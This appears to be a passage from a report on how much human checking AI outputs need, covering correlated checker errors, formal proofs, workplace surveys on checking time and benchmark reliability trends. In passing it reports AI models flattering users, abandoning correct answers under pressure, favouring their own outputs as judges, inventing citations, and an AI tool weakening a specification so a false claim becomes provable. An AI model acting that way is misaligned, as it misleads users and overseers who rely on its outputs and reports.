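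The first column gives the share of wrong answers that the system accepted. The share of accepted answers that were wrong also depends on how often the model is wrong in the first place. With the MATH results, about 12% of accepted answers would be wrong if the model got 40% of its answers wrong, but about 2% if it got 10% wrong. An organisation that wants to limit errors in accepted work would have to convert its limit into a limit on the first column's measure, and redo the conversion whenever the model's accuracy changed.

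Another limitation is that GPT-4o graded the answers on MATH and TriviaQA, so the experiments treated any grading mistakes as correct. A program graded the other two tasks. The costs in the table leave out the extra computing needed to write five answers to every problem.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

As noted earlier, having a second model review the first reduces human checking less if the two models share mistakes. Suppose the first model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and two possible checkers each judge 90% of the answers correctly. The table compares one whose mistakes are unrelated to the first model's with one that misses 60 of the 100 errors.

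| | Unrelated mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 90 | 40 |
| Right answers flagged | 90 | 40 |
| Answers accepted | 820 | 920 |
| Wrong among accepted | 10 (1.2%) | 60 (6.5%) |

Both checkers are 90% accurate, but one leaves six times as many errors in the answers it accepts. It also raises fewer false alarms and sends fewer answers to people, so it could look better to someone who never audits the accepted answers.

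Models also share mistakes outside the forecasting questions described earlier. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, according to a summary in Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026). Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Better models may therefore be worse at catching one another's remaining errors than their accuracy suggests.

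*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models on grading tasks with Jev, a model built to output decisions instead of text. Even at high reasoning effort, the language models also made nearly all of Jev's confident errors. Passing doubtful cases from one judge to another brought only small gains.

Song tested second reviews on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors in total. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different company's model found 56.7%. The outside model may simply have been better at finding errors, since two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. Even the mixed pair missed about 65 of the 150 errors,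 so people would still have needed to check material in which both models found no errors.

### Showing the evidence beside each claim

A product can also make each human check faster by quoting the source beside every claim. In the clinical audits that Chatrath and colleagues used, the agents had to cite evidence from the patient's record and the clinical policy they applied. A clinician reviewing a verdict of kidney injury can go straight to the blood test results behind it instead of searching years of records.

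Quoting a source makes a claim quicker to check, but not more likely to be right. In Ahuja's document tests, accuracy fell slightly when models had to cite sources and meet other requirements. With the earlier example's 80% detection rate and 120-minute loss, cutting a check from 6 minutes to 1 lowers the break-even error rate from 6.25% to about 1%. An organisation should then check more kinds of work, though it may spend less time overall.

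People who only glance at a quotation may miss errors they would catch by opening the source. An accurate quotation can leave out an exception in the next sentence, and readers can't tell from quotations what else the model omitted. Software can confirm that the quoted words appear in the source, but someone still has to judge whether they support the claim.

Model A in the earlier example made 70 errors in 1,000 outputs. The table shows the total cost of checking all its outputs if quotations reduce the checking time to 1 minute but also reduce the detection rate to 60%.

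| | Errors let through | Total minutes if a missed error costs 120 | Total minutes if it costs 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full check, 6 minutes | 14 | 7,680 | 90,000 |
| Quotation only, 1 minute | 28 | 4,360 | 169,000 |

The quick check is better when errors do little harm but much worse when they do serious harm. For a contract or a diagnosis, the quotation is more useful for finding where to look in the source than as a substitute for reading it.

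### Tests and formal proofs

For software and mathematics, a machine can do much of the checking. A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Tests are easy to repeat, but a program can pass all of them and still fail on an input that nobody tried.

A formal proof can show that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, for every input of a given kind. A proof checker confirms that each step follows from the last. A person who trusts the checker doesn't need to read the proof or trust the model that wrote it, because the checker would reject a proof with a confident error in its reasoning.

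Writing such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and in the process found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. This is strong evidence that AI can take over work that was once too expensive to do.

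According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that programs starting from 239 test entry points will exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on inputs under 64 MB in a modeled computing environment. A library could meet this standard and still return the wrong answer, so someone who needs correct answers would have to specify and prove correctness separately.

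People therefore still have to check that the proof is about the right thing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a proof checker can't determine whether the mathematical model of a program matches the real program, or whether the specification matches what people want. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells verification services, but their examples are easy to follow. When researchers asked Claude to model a particular piece of database software, it produced essentially a textbook description of the general method. That description passed every check but had little to do with the actual software.

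A bad specification can even make a false statement provable. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI tool translating the mistaken claim "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45) into formal language. The tool added the condition that *x* is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the claim no longer applied to anything and became true by default.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports that a verifier accepted 99.1% of a system's solutions to simple coding problems, but that only 1.9% of the accepted solutions had a proof tied to a named specification. Almost 95% contained no formal statement of what the result should be, so the verifier had proved only more basic facts, such as that the program would finish. Solutions without a proof tied to a specification may still be correct, but a buyer who saw only the 99.1% figure could easily believe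 that the system had proved its answers correct.

The team's own system requires a link to a specification for every verified component. Even so, 11.5% of its verified solutions failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 14.8% on another. This can happen when the specification is too weak. If a program should return the largest number in a list but the specification requires only a result of at least zero, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 will pass verification.

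Reviewing a specification can take much less time than reviewing the code, and people don't have to repeat the review when the code changes unless the specification changes too. But having another model review the specification brings back the problem of unreliable checkers. In a study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in specifications that language models had written.

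## How much time workers spend checking AI outputs

The 6-minute check in the earlier cost examples was an assumption. Most evidence on actual checking time comes from surveys in which people who use AI at work estimate how long they spend dealing with its output. The average estimate ranges from about one to six hours a week across surveys, but most of them combine checking with correcting, rewriting and other work. In one survey that separates these tasks, workers estimated that they spend about two hours a week on checking.

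### What the surveys count

In June 2026, Glean, a company that sells an AI assistant to businesses, announced that workers spend 6.4 hours a week "botsitting". Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) defines this as the unrecognized work of making AI usable. The table compares Glean's figure with those from Workday, which sells HR software; Zapier, which sells automation software; and Tech.co, a business technology site that can earn commission on products it links to.

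| Survey | Who answered | Work counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glean, December 2025 to January 2026 | 6,000 full-time workers in the US, UK and Australia who work mostly on a computer | Supplying context, supervising, debugging, cleaning up, switching tools | 6.4 hours a week |
| Workday, November 2025 | 3,200 full-time employees and leaders in several world regions | Correcting, rewriting, verifying | About 37% of the time saved |
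| Zapier, published January 2026 | More than 1,100 US enterprise AI users | Revising, correcting, redoing | 4.5 hours a week |
| Tech.co, published June 2026 | 300 owners and chief executives of small and medium businesses | Reviewing, editing, fact-checking | 26% of the time spent using AI |

Checking is only part of botsitting. According to Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable*, workers spend 2.2 hours a week supervising AI outputs, 1.7 hours debugging mistakes and 2.3 hours giving the AI context, such as which of several forecasts is final. Supervising, the closest of these to checking, takes about a third of the total time. Workers would have to supply much of the context even if the AI never made a mistake.

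The same workers said that AI saves them about 11 hours a week. Glean subtracts the 6.4 hours from this and concludes that more than half of the saving is lost. But some respondents may have already subtracted the time they spend fixing AI output from their estimates, in which case Glean counts that time twice.

Tech.co asked people how much time they spend "reviewing, editing, or fact-checking AI work" for every hour of AI use. Respondents chose from ranges such as 5 to 15 minutes, and Tech.co used the midpoint of each range to calculate an average of about 16 minutes, or 26% of an hour. Tech.co describes this result as 26% of the time that AI saves, but it is actually a share of the time spent using AI. If someone uses AI for ten hours a week and saves five, then 2.6 hours of review is 26% of the time spent using AI but 52% of the time saved.

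Tech.co also found that businesses that spent less than five minutes per hour on review saved the least time. Some checking may therefore be useful, but the finding doesn't show that more checking saves time, because businesses that use AI for larger tasks probably have both more time to save and more output to check.

Workday reported that workers lose 37% of the time AI saves them, but descriptions of that figure differ on whether it includes checking. Axios' *Sure, AI is speeding up work — it's also creating more* (2026) lists verifying output as part of it, while HCAMag's *AI productivity gains offset by rework costs, study finds* mentions only correcting, clarifying and rewriting. Axios adds that 85% of respondents said AI saved them one to seven hours a week, and 37% of that is about 20 minutes to 2.6 hours. Brightmine's *Employees waste 1.5 weeks a year 'correcting' AI output* gives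 Workday's own estimate of the loss as one to two hours a week.

Zapier's average is higher, at 4.5 hours, but Knowles (2026), *'AI workslop'*, describes this as time spent revising, correcting or redoing AI-generated work and doesn't mention checking. Respondents might therefore leave out checks that found nothing wrong, which make up a growing share of the work as models improve.

Other surveys cover the time needed to fix an output rather than weekly hours. The outsourcing company Connext Global found that 46% of employees who use AI thought fixing its output took about as long as doing the work by hand, and 11% thought it took longer, as HCAMag's *Is AI's time-saving benefit a myth?* reports. In a December 2026 release, Wrike (2026), which sells work-management software, reported that 61% said fixing errors takes at least as long as manual work. These answers describe outputs that needed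 fixing, so AI can still save time overall. If it saves an hour on each of nine tasks and nothing on the tenth, its user saves nine hours. But Wrike also found that reviewing and correcting take up a third of the time AI saves.

### How much time is left

Estimates of the net saving vary even more. Glean's survey implies a net saving of 4.6 hours a week (11 minus 6.4). TechRadar's *How much time is AI really saving your workers?* describes a report that found a net saving of only 14 to 16 minutes a week, with most of the saved time going on fact-checking and validation. Gaetano (2026) also reported that checking was reducing the time saved in accounting, in *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI*.

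A net figure this small is sensitive to errors in the estimates behind it, and few people can recall their week to within 10%. Suppose someone reports saving 4 hours and spending 3 hours 45 minutes checking, a net saving of 15 minutes. If they overestimated their checking time by 10%, they actually saved about 35 minutes.

Surveys by companies that sell AI products also tend to reach people who use AI a lot. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) suggests smaller savings, based on a Northeastern University survey of a broader sample of 38,375 US adults in the summer of 2026. Among workers, 55% did not use AI regularly, and 33% used it at least monthly and said it saved them at least an hour a week. The 9% who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved. Only about one in five AI users reported saving that much, so Glean's average of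 11 hours is far from typical.

In a November 2026 Gallup survey, frequent users of AI said they spend less time searching and writing, and most reported no change in mental effort (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). Checking may be tiring, for reasons covered earlier, but for most of these workers easier work elsewhere seems to offset any extra strain.

### Cleaning up after colleagues

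A worker can also spend time on AI output that someone else should have checked. Researchers at BetterUp, a workplace coaching company, and Stanford University named such output "workslop", meaning content that looks like good work but lacks the substance to move a task forward. They surveyed 1,150 workers (404 Media, *AI ‘Workslop’ Is Killing Productivity and Making Workers Miserable*). Around 40% had received workslop in the previous month, and each instance took about two hours to deal with (Scott, *The Workslop Crisis*, Workday).

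The researchers converted the time into money using workers' own estimates. Fortune (2025) reports a cost of $186 per employee per month, or more than $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 people. These figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the roughly 40% of employees who receive workslop, since $186 a month for all 10,000 would be about $22 million a year. At $40 an hour, $186 pays for about 4.7 hours a month, so those employees would lose slightly more than an hour a week.

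These figures depend on recipients recognizing AI-generated work. They may blame AI for a bad memo that a colleague wrote unaided, or fail to recognize a polished AI-generated memo that contains a confident error. In a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, Lockey and Gillespie found that 61% had avoided revealing when they used AI and 55% had passed off AI-generated material as their own. The original figures also lack a comparison with the time people spent fixing colleagues' poor work before AI.

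The problem may be more common elsewhere. In an international study, about 66% of workers had spent extra time checking colleagues' poor AI output, according to the Israeli news site Walla's *ה-AI חסך לכם זמן?* (2026) ("Did AI save you time?"). Data from freelance marketplaces provide some further evidence. They show rising demand for people to clean up AI work, according to Southern's *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers* (2026).

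Tate and Yang's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* describes how AI moves effort from the person who creates a document to the person who reviews it. The creator used to do about 80% of the work, and now the reviewer does. The percentage comes from an industry panel discussion in New Zealand, not from measurements.

Even if they are right, reviewers don't necessarily spend longer on each document. Suppose a report used to take 8 hours to write and 2 to review. If AI cuts the writing to 30 minutes and the review still takes 2 hours, the reviewer's share of the total time rises from 20% to 80%. The reviewer's workload grows if creators send more reports or worse ones, and Tate and Yang say both happen. A creator can produce a plausible 50-page report in under half an hour, and reviewers who can't keep up sometimes let errors through.

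### Long hours and skipped checks

Two TechRadar headlines from October 2026 seem to contradict each other. On 19 October, Cawley (2026) reported that workers were spending more time correcting AI-generated content than doing actual work. Ten days later, Cawley's *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* reported that almost no workers were checking what AI told them.

The other surveys don't fully support either headline. Workers in Glean's survey spent 37% of their AI time on botsitting and 36% on producing work with AI, but the 6.4 hours of botsitting is only 16% of a 40-hour week. In a survey of over 1,000 employed US adults by Resume Now, which makes an AI résumé builder, 35% said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it (Trade and Industry Development, *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output*, 2026). Most said they review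 it more often. Among people who use AI every day, 77% told Workday that they review its work at least as carefully as work done by people (BetaNews, *Almost 40 percent of AI time savings lost to fixing low-quality output*).

Heavy correction of AI outputs can coexist with little verification, partly because averages hide differences between workers. In Zapier's survey, 35% spent five or more hours a week revising or redoing AI output, while 42% spent less than three, according to Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week*.

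The same person can also check one output carefully and accept the next unread. Glean's respondents reported 6.4 hours of botsitting, yet 41% of AI users said they sometimes deliver AI-generated work they couldn't explain, and 12% said they knowingly send out work they believe is wrong. Glean's more widely quoted figure, that 69% admit to "botshitting", is less useful for measuring verification because it also seems to cover behavior such as using unapproved tools, which people can do even if they check every output.

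The third reason, which matters most for confident errors, is that people can spend hours correcting a text without verifying it. Someone who shortens an AI-written report, changes its tone and fixes its headings is correcting faults they can see, and may miss a wrong date in a well-written sentence. In an October 2026 survey by the document software company Templafy (2026), 95% of knowledge workers said they edit AI-generated documents before using them for business, but this editing may not include checking the facts.

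Long hours of correction may also lead people to skip checks. Glean argues that tired workers lower their standards and that their unchecked work creates more cleanup for others. In its survey, 82% of heavy AI users reported at least one form of botshitting, compared with 50% of light users. But heavy users also handle more AI output and so have more chances to pass on unchecked work, so tiredness may explain only part of the difference.

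### Self-reports and observed time

People can be badly wrong about how AI affects their time. In a randomised trial that the research nonprofit METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut the time they took by 24%, and afterwards they believed the cut had been 20%. The tasks actually took them 19% longer when they could use AI, although the trial was small and the true increase could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%.

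METR also labeled screen recordings to see how the developers spent their time. On tasks where they could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time, or roughly five minutes per hour, reviewing and cleaning up its output. This is the most direct measurement of the work covered by the surveys, though like them, it combines checking with correcting. It is about a third of Tech.co's 16 minutes, but METR's hours include time when developers worked without AI, while Tech.co asked only about hours of AI use.

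Review caused only part of the slowdown. A task that would take 60 minutes without AI took about 71 minutes with it, including about 6 minutes of review and cleanup. Even if all 6 of those minutes were extra, they would explain just over half of the delay. Writing prompts and waiting for answers also took time.

The slowdown is out of date. METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, and in February 2026 it reported that developers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers 4% less. Both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The first trial still shows that self-reports can be unreliable, because its developers misjudged even the direction of AI's effect on their own work.

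Outside software, data on working time rarely separate checking from other tasks. Burleigh (2026) reports in *AI promised supreme productivity, but it’s actually straining workloads for employees* that among workers who use AI, time spent on email doubled and focused work sessions fell by 9%. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day* that heavy AI users spend up to 90 minutes more at work per day. In a later article, *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, Wilkins attributes the extra time to checking AI work, but the 90-minute figure covers the whole working day. People with growing workloads may also be more likely to start using AI.

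In *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues randomly assigned over 6,000 workers at 56 firms to receive Microsoft's AI assistant or go without it. Those who used the assistant spent half an hour less per week reading email and finished documents 12% faster. Microsoft sells the product, but the experiment used recorded activity rather than workers' recollections. The results don't show how carefully anyone checked the documents, and skipping checks would also save time.

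### When nobody checks

Court filings provide the clearest record of people failing to check AI outputs. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions about filings that contained material invented by AI, most often citations to cases that don't exist. By spring 2026, it included more than 1,000 decisions. Many of the filings came from people representing themselves, but many others were written by lawyers.

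Checking whether a case exists takes a few minutes at most and would catch nearly every invented citation, so these errors suggest that nobody checked. They are less useful for estimating how often lawyers overlook subtler errors, such as citing a real case that doesn't support the argument.

The database can't be used to calculate an error rate. It covers only filings that led a court to comment, so it leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed or that lawyers quietly withdrew. It also doesn't count accurate AI-assisted filings. A rising number of decisions could reflect more careless lawyers, wider use of AI or more alert judges.

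Neither Deloitte Australia nor the government noticed the errors in the A$440,000 report mentioned earlier before it was published. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, then found that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model, and repaid the final instalment of its fee. The refund understates the loss from these errors because it leaves out the damage to the firm's reputation and the time other people spent finding and correcting them.

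### Error rates and checking time

The benchmarks measure how often a model is wrong and the surveys measure how long people say they spend checking it, but none of these studies measures both. The surveys also can't show a trend over time. Workday found that 37% of savings went on rework in November 2025, and Wrike found about a third in December 2026, but the two surveys used different questions and respondents.

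Glean compared users of different AI tools. Among Claude users, 92% reported at least one form of botshitting, compared with 71% for ChatGPT, 56% for Gemini and 34% for Microsoft Copilot. Glean suggests that people may trust more capable tools too much, but it didn't compare how often the tools were wrong. It compared how productive their users felt, and ChatGPT users reported the largest gains, at 67%, compared with 59% for Claude. Glean warns that the comparison doesn't show that any tool causes the behavior. The tools may attract different people, and heavy users report more botshitting.

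A direct test would give the same workers outputs from two models with known errors, then record how long they spend checking and how many errors they catch. The HalluHard graders did part of this, taking about five minutes per claim. At that speed, checking a 40-claim memo would take more than three hours, however many errors it contained. A more accurate model would reduce correction time, but it would reduce checking time only if people decided to check less. Glean's respondents spend 2.2 hours a week supervising AI, which isn't enough to check even one such memo at that speed, so most of them probably already check less thoroughly than the graders did.

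## Whether better benchmark scores mean more trustworthy outputs in use

The best net score on AA-Omniscience, the factual recall test that subtracts a point for every wrong answer, rose from about 5 in November 2025 to 67 in December 2026. The outputs people use at work may not have improved as much, because their questions differ from those in the test and the evidence from outside benchmarks is more mixed. If those outputs have improved as much, many people can safely check them less.

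### AA-Omniscience scores over a year

| Date | Questions | Highest net score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Original | 4.8 | Claude 4.1 Opus |
| 4 March 2026 | Original | 33 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
| 24 April 2026 | Original | 33 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
| 5 September 2026 | Original | 44 | GPT-6 Astra |
| December 2026 | Version 1.1 | 67 | Claude Fable 5.2 |

On the March results page from Jackson and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored twice as high as its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which scored 16. The two models were about equally accurate, but the newer one abstained more often and got 22% of the questions wrong, compared with 40% for the older one. Its users would have received about half as many wrong answers.

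The next rise in net score was less useful to a checker. Jackson and colleagues report that in September, Claude Fable 5.1 had a net score of 43, one point behind GPT-6 Astra, and an accuracy of 67%. Its net score was 10 points higher than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had led in March and April, but it got slightly more questions wrong (24% compared with 22%). Because it answered more questions, a smaller share of its answers were wrong (26% compared with 29%). But someone checking every answer would have had about 90 to check per 100 questions instead of fewer than 80.

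The December score is not directly comparable with the earlier ones because Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the questions in October. Artificial Analysis reports that most models score lower on the new, harder set, so the rise from 44 to 67 probably understates the progress since September. But the company also corrected faulty questions, which could have raised some scores, so the true gain can't be calculated from these two numbers.

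### Which known weaknesses have faded

Another way to measure progress is to repeat old experiments on new models. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to estimate how much of the original effect remained at the end of September 2026. They classed 22 findings as expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the effect remained. Another 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had grown stronger.

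The finding that models often invent references no longer holds for some models. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. When Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, these models rarely invented a reference, but some other models still invent them. This is a large improvement on a realistic task, but invented references are among the easiest errors to catch. Errors that take more knowledge to spot, such as false statements about specialised subjects, have become less common but have not disappeared.

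The study found that models' praise now follows a user's stated preference more strongly. But six of the eleven findings about flattery and deception no longer held, including the tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user challenges it. News reports that models now flatter their users more were therefore only partly right. University of Arizona News' *Study* (September 2026) describes less reassuring results from seven models that researchers pressed with false claims over a conversation. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, which a test with one question and one answer would miss.

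Two of the three strengthened findings affect people who use AI to check AI outputs. Someone who says they like a draft before asking a model to review it may get more agreement than the draft deserves. Models acting as judges also favor their own outputs more than they used to, so a model may be too lenient when it reviews its own work. Users can reduce both problems by not sharing their opinion and by asking a different company's model to do the review.

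The study may overstate how quickly weaknesses in general disappear. Developers have a strong reason to fix famous failures, such as miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry", and can train on the published prompts, while obscure failures get less attention. Губайловский points out in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more") that even the famous ones fade at very different speeds. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic about six weeks after researchers described the habit, while a stereotype of Black women as resilient lasted more than three years. About 60% of the weaknesses were still noticeable two years after publication.

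### Easy tasks, attempted more than once

People expect to check difficult work, but they may not think of checking something easy. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested models on easy tasks in *Humanity's First Exam*, whose name plays on the much harder Humanity's Last Exam. They used three kinds of measure:

- pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is right.
- pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four attempts is right.
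- pass^4 is the chance that all four attempts are right.

If each attempt has the same chance *p* of being right, independently of the others, then

pass@4 = 1 − (1 − p)⁴

pass^4 = p⁴

| pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 6% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 66% |
| 97% | over 99.99% | 89% |

pass@4 is a sensible measure when something can pick out the right answer cheaply, as a proof checker can. When people use every output as it comes, pass^4 is closer to what they experience.

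*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts, in 136 families of four closely related ones. One prompt shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs in front are not steaming. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. A model scores on the strictest measure, family pass^4, only by succeeding consistently across both repeated attempts and related prompts.

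The top five models scored 96% to 98% on pass@1 but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Independent errors could produce a drop of this size, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get five answers in a row right only 86% of the time. The lower score is therefore not evidence that these models are erratic in a way that pass@1 misses. But even a small error rate adds up quickly, and a person who gave such a model 20 tasks a day would get at least one wrong answer on almost half of all days.

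The top five also scored 100% on the family version of pass@4, so they could do every kind of task in the test, but not on every attempt. Asking again can therefore expose many of their errors.

The failure rates overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts and the failure would look absurd to most people. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. People who work only with text would probably see fewer of these errors than people who use AI to read charts or photographs.

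In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models answered 161 difficult questions about scientific images three times each. The models answered similar numbers of questions correctly at least once, but the top scorers were far more consistent. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 103 questions (64%) correctly all three times. A higher score on a test like this can therefore mean that a user is less likely to get a wrong answer to a question the model is able to answer.

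### Agents have become more accurate faster than more reliable

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues looked for the same kind of progress in agents. The Princeton team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, where an agent might change a booking or issue a refund. Because other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, the team used only the other 26.

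Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, changed the data format and deliberately made some tools fail. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence. The measure of reliability combined consistency, resistance to these changes and the quality of the confidence ratings. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, even though accuracy had risen considerably.

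Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination, which determines whether people can check only the doubtful outputs, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A manager could therefore estimate more accurately how many of an agent's outputs are wrong without knowing any better which ones to check.

The team's measure of consistency needs careful reading. For each task, it is

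consistency = (2p − 1)²

where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, but so does one that always fails. Suppose an older agent fails a task on all five attempts and a newer one succeeds on three. The score falls from 1 to 0.04, although the newer agent is more capable. As models begin to solve hard tasks some of the time, their progress can lower this score, so flat consistency doesn't mean that agents have stopped improving.

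Even so, the lower score reflects extra work for the user. People soon stop giving an agent a task that it always fails, but if it succeeds three times out of five, they may keep using it and have to check the result every time.

The tests cover a narrow range of work, and the team used only one software setup for each benchmark. The team found clear progress on safety. In the customer service tasks, the newest models broke far fewer rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

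### Evidence from closer to everyday use

Neither benchmark shows how often chatbots mislead the public. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* comes closer. The British fact-checking charity spent ten weeks asking several leading chatbots the same questions every day, and its staff assessed the replies to 22 of them by hand. They compared the replies with their own model answers and scored them on five criteria:

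- whether the claims were accurate
- whether the chatbot cited good sources and admitted uncertainty
- whether the information was up to date
- whether the answer stayed materially the same over time
- whether it treated political questions in a balanced way

Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims around the more sensitive civic questions. But some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Someone in Scotland could therefore get an answer that is correct for England without being told that it doesn't apply to them. A test like AA-Omniscience may miss this kind of error, because questions with more than one possible answer are revised or discarded.

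Asking each chatbot about the same 22 subjects every day for ten weeks would produce about 1,540 replies per chatbot. This repetition helps find answers that change from day to day, and one chatbot did abandon a coherent answer. But 22 subjects are too few to estimate how often chatbots are wrong in general. The report is also the first in a series, so it can't yet show whether they are improving.

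Real users also ask about matters on which the models disagree. Lenz, a fact-checking company, gave a panel of leading models 997 claims that users had submitted. The models did not all give the same verdict on 63% of the claims, but they rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 for 76% of their answers. When two models give different verdicts, at least one is wrong, so some of those confident answers must have been errors. However, many of the disagreements were about claims that are neither clearly true nor clearly false, and people probably send a fact-checking service claims they already doubt.

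Developers can see far more everyday use than outside researchers can. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for hallucinations on cases that users had flagged, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In October it used the same kind of test for two cheaper models, as described in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Flagged cases are more realistic than exam questions, but they leave out the confident errors that no user noticed.

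Testing a new model on cases that users flagged in an old one can also exaggerate progress. Suppose each model gets 5% of all questions wrong, and half of their errors are on the same questions. If users flag a sample of the old model's errors, the new model will get only half of those questions wrong. The error rate will seem to have halved, although the new model makes just as many errors overall. To avoid this, a developer would have to grade a random sample of conversations, including those in which nobody complained.

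OpenAI's revised launch figures put the hallucination rate at 2% for GPT-6 Astra and 9.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those rates came from cases that users had flagged in older models, that selection could explain part of the difference. OpenAI also simulated the use of GPT-6 Astra on internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. That method starts from ordinary work instead of complaints, but OpenAI used it to forecast misaligned behavior, not factual errors.

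One kind of error that got through, references to works that don't exist, can be counted directly in scientific papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and found that such references rose sharply after language models became widely used. It conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 in 2025 alone. Preprint servers and journals caught only a fraction.

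This does not necessarily contradict Queen and Zou's finding that invented references have almost vanished, because the two studies measure different things. Papers from 2025 relied on older models than those released in autumn 2026. The total number of invented references also depends on how much people use AI. If a new model invents references one-fifth as often, but people ask it for six times as many, the total rises by 20%. Yin's count for 2026 will be a better test of whether the newest models have reduced errors in published work.

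### Why users may not see the gains

One reason is that many people don't use the top-ranked models. On Humanity's First Exam, some of the faster, cheaper models scored far below the top five. Among the 12 representative models that Kelly and colleagues show, the lowest family pass^4 is 18.6%. Developers do pass improvements on to cheaper models. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes bringing Astra's advances in factuality to both models. But an organisation that reads about a leading model and buys a cheaper one can't assume it will have the same error rate.

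People also give better models harder work. Suppose an older model does 100 routine tasks and gets 4 wrong. A new model gets 1% of routine tasks wrong and is good enough to use for difficult tasks, where it gets 10% wrong. If people give it the 100 routine tasks and 50 difficult ones, it makes 6 errors in 150 tasks, which is still 4%. The new model is better at routine tasks, but its users see the same error rate and more errors in total.

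Few people would have given earlier models medical research, for example. Princeton CITP's *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* describes a test in which agents drew conclusions from medical evidence. The measure, factual F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of an agent's claims that are correct and the share of the key facts that it covers. An agent would score 0.33 if half of its claims were correct and it covered a quarter of the key facts. The best system scored 0.337 in controlled conditions. A doctor would have to check such a conclusion for both errors and omissions.

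The last reason is that people may check less as they come to trust a model. Suppose a model gets 6% of its outputs wrong, and its users check every output and catch 80% of the errors. Errors remain in 1.2% of the finished work. If a new model gets only 2% wrong, and users check half of its outputs and still catch 80% of the errors in those, the finished work has the same 1.2% error rate. If they check only a quarter, the rate rises to 1.6%, so the finished work is worse even though the model makes a third as many mistakes.

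Users can't easily tell which of these situations they are in, because if they stop checking outputs, they also stop finding errors, and the model can seem to have become reliable. This is another reason to keep auditing a sample of accepted outputs.

### The case that errors in use have fallen

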